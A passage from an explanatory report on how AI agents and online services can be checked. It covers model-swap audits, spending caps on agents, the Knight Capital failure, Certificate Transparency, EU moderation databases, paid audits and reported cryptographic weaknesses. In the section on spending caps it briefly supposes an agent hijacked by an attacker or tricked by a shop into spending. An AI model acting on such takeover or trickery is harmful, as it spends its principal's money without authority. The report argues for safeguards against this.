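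*API-TAIL* never detected a 10 percent swap in its worst case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model running on its developer's own platform. When another provider ran that older version, the test detected the swap 69 percent of the time, so how a company runs a model can matter as much as which model it is. TokenRhythm also simulated dishonest providers by mixing answers from two models, so the results don't show how well the test would do against real ones.

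One audit takes less than 16 cents in fees and a few minutes of GPU time, so auditors can easily repeat it. Repeating it matters if few providers cheat. Suppose 5 of 100 providers swap a tenth of their answers, and the test catches all 5 but wrongly flags honest providers at the highest rate that TokenRhythm measured. It would flag between 6 and 7 of the 95 honest providers. Auditing every flagged provider again with new prompts would probably clear all or nearly all of the honest ones.

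These tests assess a provider's answers as a group and can't show which model produced a particular answer. They also require a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can audit companies that serve Llama or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Proofs that hide the weights would suit closed models much better, but only the provider can produce them.

### Limits that apply whatever the agent is doing

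A proof can show that a model did its arithmetic correctly, but whether the answer is right depends on facts outside the calculation. The proof would be equally valid whether the model named Madrid or another city as the capital of Spain. In the Philadelphia case, a perfect proof would have shown that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false tip.

A limit on actions is useful even when no one can predict how the system will behave. If an agent uses a payment card with a $300 cap, the card's owner can't lose more than $300 through it, whether the agent misread the request, an attacker took over the agent or a shop tricked it. An automated monitor, by contrast, has to judge each payment.

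Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the heads of public services and established businesses, recommends such limits because services often can't tell when an agent is at work. Loosemore would have a service check an agent's signature and the permission it carries when it offers them. Before anything important, the service would also apply limits of its own, whoever seems to be asking:

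- **Caps and narrow permissions** restrict how much an account can spend and which actions it can take.
- **Fresh confirmation** means asking the person again before an unusual or irreversible step.
- **Receipts** let people see what an agent did in their name and challenge it.
- **Undo** gives them a way to reverse it.

Caps are the most effective safeguard when nobody is monitoring the system, but they have to limit the right total. A limit of $100 per purchase allows a faulty agent to spend $100,000 in a thousand purchases. A limit of $300 a day prevents that, but if nobody notices the fault for 72 days, as happened with the Philadelphia tip, the loss could still reach $21,600. People can notice a fault sooner if they read the receipts.

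Asking people for fresh confirmation is only as useful as the attention they give the request, and that attention was poor in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. Undoing an action works for a hotel booking with free cancellation, but not for a message someone has already read.

Loosemore thinks early schemes for signed payment permissions show that this approach can work, but doesn't yet know whether it will work for benefits, health care or housing. Two difficulties are that the damage there is harder to add up than money and that many small, permitted actions can overwhelm a service. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400 percent after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. A limit of one objection per household would have stopped few of these objections, and most of those households may have had a right to object.

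### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock traders have had to limit fast software for much longer. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight traded more than 397 million shares. The firm lost over $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

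Knight's software sent more than 100,000 orders in 72 seconds, the time a reviewer at the imaginary service spends on one action, so no reviewer could have kept up. But staff had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them, according to Advisor.ca. This may be because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts.

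Knight also had risk-monitoring software and a set limit on how much of its capital it could commit. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had not connected the software to the system that entered orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop the orders. Knight kept sending them while its technicians looked for the cause. A connected limit could have stopped the orders before anyone found the cause.

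WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Rule 15c3-5, an American regulation in effect since 2011, requires firms with direct market access to have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the first case the Securities and Exchange Commission brought under the rule. The SEC (2013) also faulted the firm for not properly reviewing whether its controls worked.

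The Knight case shows what can happen without an enforced limit, but not how often such limits prevent losses. Firms rarely publish the orders their controls stop, and because every firm must have controls, there is no comparison group without them. The case also gives a reason to test limits regularly with harmless orders, since a limit that isn't connected can appear to work until it is needed.

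### When a limit stops everyone

Markets also have a limit that applies to all traders at once. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 13 percent fall halts it for another 15. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. US markets adopted the first version of this rule after the crash of October 1987. The halts are meant to give people time to think, and unlike a cap, they don't restrict how much anyone can lose.

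The present system stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group included the exchanges that run the system, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without it.

Critics argue that a trading halt can bring on the fall it is meant to contain, because traders who see the threshold approaching rush to sell while they still can. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues found this "magnet effect" in a mathematical model of a market. China's experience fits the argument. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5 percent and an end to trading for the day after 7 percent. Prices hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed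 within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. Share prices were already under pressure, so the thresholds may have sped up the falls without causing them.

The same could happen online with any quota that agents share. If a ticket shop stops all sales once agents have bought 1,000 seats, every agent has a reason to buy early, and customers who buy for themselves lose out when sales stop. A separate cap for each account gives agents much less reason to rush, since one customer's purchases don't use up another's allowance. This cap works only if people can't easily open more accounts.

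### Field data that would show limits work

No comparable field data on limits for online agents exist yet. Banks could start with their own records by applying various caps to last year's purchases by agents. They would count the losses each cap would have prevented and the legitimate purchases it would have refused. This would cost little, but it can't show how agents and customers would respond to a cap, for example by splitting a large purchase into several small ones.

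A payment company could test whether a spending cap reduces losses by randomly giving half of its customers' agents a daily cap that the company enforces and leaving the other half with the existing rules. If 1 account in 10,000 had a serious case of unwanted spending each month, two groups of 500,000 accounts would each produce about 50 cases a month. The company should compare the total losses and the largest ones as well as the number of cases, because a cap may make every case smaller without changing how many there are. It should also count losses that move to the customers' other cards.

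The company would record how many legitimate purchases the cap blocked and how many customers raised it or switched it off, because inconvenience to customers matters as much as the losses the cap prevents. If most customers soon raised a $300 cap to $5,000, that would show the company had set it too low for ordinary life, even if losses had fallen in the first month.

Public services would need a different measure. A benefits office could choose regions at random and limit how many applications each account there can submit in a week. It would then count the false applications that reached staff, the time staff spent on them and the eligible people who got their money late. Charities and carers who apply for many people would reach the limit first, so the office should report their results separately.

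## Who runs the checks, and what do they depend on?

Knight Capital's limit failed because nobody had made sure it was connected. Signatures, logs and audits also depend on whoever runs them. The system that protects website certificates has been tested for longer than most such systems, and its record is public.

### A public log of certificates

A browser accepts a website's certificate if it comes from an organisation the browser trusts, called a *certificate authority*. Any of several hundred authorities can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and produced at least 531 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar's records were too poor to establish a final count. Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that someone used one of the certificates to intercept the connections of people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about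 the break-in for more than a month. The certificates had valid signatures, so browsers that checked them found nothing wrong.

DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. The Dutch government had also used DigiNotar's certificates, so when browsers stopped accepting them, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear goods through customs electronically.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets site owners see every certificate issued in their name. It works like this:

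1. The authority sends each new certificate to several log operators. Each operator returns a signed promise to add it to a public log, usually within 24 hours.
2. The authority includes these promises in the certificate. The main browsers reject a certificate that doesn't have promises from at least two logs.
3. The operators add the certificate to their logs.
4. Site owners, or monitoring services that work for them, download the new entries and look for certificates that nobody ordered.

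*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines each log as a tree of hashes. Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root, and signs the root. To confirm that the third certificate is in the log, a checker needs only three other hashes: one for the fourth certificate, one for the first pair and one for the last four certificates. The checker combines these with the hash of the third certificate and sees whether the result matches the root.

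Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one 32-byte hash. Thirty doublings take a log from one certificate to just over a billion, so proving that a log of that size contains a particular certificate takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A similar proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. When a log of four certificates grows to eight, the old root becomes the root of the new tree's left half. Combining it with one hash covering the four new certificates gives the new root. An operator that had secretly deleted an old certificate could not produce a hash that connects the two roots.

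Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, finds that in practice people have to trust the log operators, although Laurie argued that they wouldn't need to because anyone can check the operators' work. None of the browsers with published information on this checks for itself that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking the operator would reveal which site the person is visiting. For users who have agreed to it, Chrome checks a random portion of certificates through a service that Google runs. Otherwise, browsers rely on the operators to keep their promises to log certificates. Browsers accept these promises from only seven or eight operators, and a dishonest authority would need two of them to cooperate. That is still a clear improvement on 2011, when a dishonest authority could act alone.

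### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina cancelled five within about half an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days, according to the dates in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The certificates were in the public logs, but no one wrote about them on a public forum until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one.

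Cloudflare was better placed than most companies to notice the certificates, because it operates logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its system did not raise alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. It had not filtered its other alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them, and because there were too many, it had not switched alerts on for every domain it owned. Cloudflare then misjudged two private reports about the certificates and began to investigate only after a report on a public mailing list. Zhang (2025) noted in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid on 3 September.

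Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had made them for internal testing and had destroyed the secret keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did.

The discovery also involved some luck. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 accept certificates that are not in any log, so an impostor could have used these just as well if Fina had not logged them. In its explanation, Fina even treated their publication as a consequence of the error. Cloudflare replied that Fina's error was signing certificates for an address without permission from the company that controls it, not publishing them.

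A log makes discovery possible, but someone has to check it. Laurie warned in 2014 that logs too large for anyone to watch "may as well not exist". In this case, checking should have required little judgement, because a company that keeps a complete list of the certificates it has ordered can have software compare the list with the logs and report any certificate that isn't on it. Keeping such a list takes work for a company with as many domains as Cloudflare, but far less than reading every alert.

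Most site owners rely on a monitoring service to check for certificates issued for their domains. Liu, Li and colleagues note in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that nothing in the current system ensures that these services do this properly. Earlier studies found that five popular services could not always return every certificate for a domain.

### Two official counts of the same decisions

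Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post has to send a short statement of its reasons to a public database. The largest platforms also publish summary reports twice a year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period in which the reports had to follow a common format. The platforms had sent the database 630 million statements.

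The table gives the number of times each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its own rules. The two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
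| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report listed more than 170 times as many actions as it had sent to the database. The gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, or that anyone meant to hide something. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the reports and the database entries, and interpret the two duties differently. X had the worst database entries of the eight platforms but one of the best reports. The law requires platforms to send entries without undue delay, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

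Some figures look wrong even without a second source to check them against. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its software caught 0.15 percent of rule-breaking material posted by users, compared with 52 percent for Facebook and 93.8 percent for TikTok. YouTube probably calculated this figure differently from the other two, in which case the figures are not comparable despite the common format.

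Platforms can also avoid the database more easily than certificate authorities can avoid certificate logs. A browser rejects a certificate that lacks promises from log operators to record it, so few people can use certificates from an authority that skips the logs. But a platform's decision to remove a post takes effect whether or not the platform reports it. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check the reports before publication and that platforms register hashes of the files. This would catch formatting errors and later changes, but not decisions that a platform never sent to the database.

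Users could help find those. Platforms already have to tell people why they removed a post. If each notice included the number of its database entry, the recipient could look up the entry.

### Audits that the audited company pays for

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. In most of the first reports, published in late 2024, the auditors gave a negative overall opinion. Failing a single duty is enough for a negative opinion, though, and the auditors found that the platforms had met many of their other duties. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones readers most wanted to know about.

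Each platform chooses its own auditor. The law bars firms from auditing a platform if they have recently sold it related services, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason not to be too harsh.

Online advertisers hire verification companies to keep their advertisements away from bots, which load pages but won't buy anything. The advertisers may not know whether these checks work. In March 2025 Adalytics, a firm that researches online advertising, reported that advertisements from many large brands and US government bodies had been shown to bots for years, including some that identified themselves as bots. The report criticised three leading verification companies: DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and HUMAN Security.

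The companies disputed the findings. DoubleVerify replied that it removes many bot visits from the count after the advertisement has appeared, so that advertisers don't pay for them. If DoubleVerify is right, an advertiser may have lost nothing when its advertisement was shown to a bot. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics that May.

Adalytics relied largely on records from programs that visit web pages and save what they find. These records can show that bots received advertisements, but they are not a random sample of traffic, so they don't measure the share of bots that the verification companies miss. An advertiser could check whether it was charged for advertisements shown to bots by comparing known bot visits with its invoices, but it would need detailed records from every company that handled the advertisement.

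### Ritual, and security in place of trust

All three verification companies had accreditation from the Media Rating Council, an industry body that has auditors examine how such firms measure traffic. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power gave reasons to doubt this kind of assurance. He argued that auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations then learn to produce the records that auditors like to see. Such audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassure outsiders without establishing whether the work is any good.

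In her Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill made the related argument that targets and audits can distort professional work and damage the trust they are supposed to restore.

Defenders of audits can point out that auditors have issued negative opinions on platforms, whereas audits meant only to reassure would have passed every platform. Required reports also give outsiders claims they can dispute. Trujillo and colleagues could find the gap in YouTube's figures only because YouTube had to publish both numbers. Power's criticism still applies well to an audit that examines only procedures, but less well to a body like Appeals Centre Europe, whose staff look at the disputed posts.

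A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that Power's worry can be justified and that better rules can help. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

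Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new ones, they were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of content moderation, so the results may not carry over to online systems.

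In *Securing Trust Online* (2001), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum raised a more basic objection. She argued that security can displace trust instead of supporting it. Trusting people means accepting that they could let you down. If a system identifies everyone, watches them and blocks whatever they shouldn't do, people don't have to take that risk and have no chance to prove trustworthy. She also pointed out that security measures mostly guard against outsiders, whereas some of the worst harm online comes from respectable companies that people have already let in. For example, a signature that keeps impostors from using a well-known agent's name doesn't restrict how the agent's operator uses the customer's data.

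One reply is that safety is often all that people want from strangers. A customer whose agent has a $300 spending cap doesn't need to trust every shop the agent visits. Checks can also give people evidence that helps them decide whom to trust, which is what O'Neill asks for. Nissenbaum's point about insiders is harder to answer, because the companies that run the checks are insiders too.

### Who decides which agents get in

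Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Any operator can publish a key and sign its agent's requests under Web Bot Auth, but Cloudflare decides which operators it recognises. Critics worry that a few network companies will decide which agents may use the web. If one of these companies rejects an operator, that operator could lose access to millions of sites at once without any site owner having made the decision. Cloudflare also offers sites a way to charge AI crawlers for access, so it has a commercial interest in which crawlers get in and on what terms.

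Certificate logs show how this can happen without anyone planning it. So many people use Chrome that website owners need certificates that work in it, and they have no reason to use a log that Chrome doesn't accept. Treitz concludes that Google in effect also chooses which logs other browsers trust, and some of those logs are Google's own.

Cloudflare's defenders reply that site owners can override its choices and that Akamai and Vercel also verify signatures. Small sites could hardly check agents without help from such a company. Concentrated power can also make enforcement easier. After people found in the logs that Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued improper certificates, Google could punish it by having Chrome stop trusting its certificates. The makers of a hundred small browsers would have found it much harder to agree on that penalty.

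The argument about site owners would be stronger if most of them reviewed their settings, but many probably keep whatever their provider recommends. A new operator with no reputation is then in a similar position to people who can't get a personhood credential. Both need a quick way to appeal to someone other than the company that refused them.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Even an honest and attentive checker depends on cryptography that nobody can break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had reported their findings to the US government.

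OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the cryptographic methods their findings affect. Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings only weaken the assumptions behind those methods or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

The findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. NIST chose them to withstand quantum computers, but they also protect against these weaknesses. The US government has urged organisations to switch to them sooner, and eight companies, including Apple, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, supported this in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several more years but now plan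 to make it in the first half of 2027.

If someone learned to forge signatures made with a certain method, every tester who checked a forgery would get the same wrong answer. Signed web requests, certificates, provenance records and payment mandates all depend on signatures that nobody can forge. Certificate logs do too, and their original design requires operators to sign with RSA or an elliptic-curve method. Outsiders don't know whether the weaknesses affect either method.

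The danger depends partly on how long a signature has to last. An agent's signed request expires within a day at most, so an operator that changes signing methods in time faces little risk from old signatures. But a photograph's provenance record may matter in court ten years later. Once people can forge the old signatures, they can make a new record that looks ten years old.

Hash trees offer some protection here, as long as the hash method stays sound. If a news agency enters the hash of each record in a public log today, and other people keep copies of the log's root, a later forgery will have no entry under that root. Hash proofs are also small. The proof for an entry in a log of a billion certificates is less than half the size of a post-quantum ML-DSA signature, which takes up 2,420 bytes. This is one reason Google and Cloudflare have been testing certificates that rely more on hash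 trees.

Researchers are testing the new methods as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no live system used. Anthropic has since published theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms that organisations are planning to adopt. Johnson reports that the algorithms' foundations may be weaker than expected, but not by enough to stop using them. The joint statement describes this work as unrelated to the undisclosed findings. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) sensibly concludes that organisations should prepare to replace any algorithm quickly instead of relying on one.

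For now, the public has to trust the companies' description of the weaknesses. The companies have good reason to withhold their methods, since publishing them could help attackers. Because two companies made such discoveries separately, it is more likely that the problem is real and that someone less careful will find it. The companies could publish a hash of their proofs now without revealing anything about the methods. Once the details were safe to release, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the proofs had existed in December 2026.

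### How to test a checker

A company could run a simple test of its certificate monitoring by ordering a certificate for one of its own addresses without telling the staff who watch the logs, then timing how long they take to ask about it. If Cloudflare had tried this with 1.1.1.1 in early 2024, it would have learned that its alerts did not cover numerical addresses. Customers of a monitoring service could test it the same way.

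Researchers could test the EU database by collecting removal notices from 1,000 users of each platform and looking for the matching entries. If the platforms' own reports are right, researchers should find entries for about 650 of TikTok's decisions and only about six of YouTube's. They would need to recruit users at random, since people who are angry about a removal may not be typical. Platforms would also have to put entry numbers on the notices. Finding nearly all of a platform's entries would show that its database record was close to complete, but not that its decisions were right.

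Only a couple of dozen services are large enough to require these audits, which is too few to test auditors with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. But the Commission could still assign the auditors itself, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a random tenth of their work. If the second team regularly found failures that the first had missed, readers would have reason to doubt the 90 percent that wasn't repeated. The Commission should publish the results of these checks for each auditing firm, so that firms face consequences for missing failures.

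An advertising buyer could arrange with several publishers to send 10,000 automated visits to pages that carry its advertisements, then count how many appear on the final bill. This would directly test DoubleVerify's reply. The buyer should also count how many genuine visits the verification company rejects, because a company could catch every bot by rejecting all visits.

Researchers could also test whether network companies judge agents by conduct or by name. They could send two identical, well-behaved agents to the same 1,000 sites, one signed by a famous company that had agreed to take part and the other by a new operator. If the sites refused the first agent 5 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, some of that gap might be reasonable caution towards an unfamiliar operator, so the researchers should repeat the test after the new operator had behaved well for six months. If the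 gap had hardly narrowed, the network companies would be giving very little weight to good conduct.
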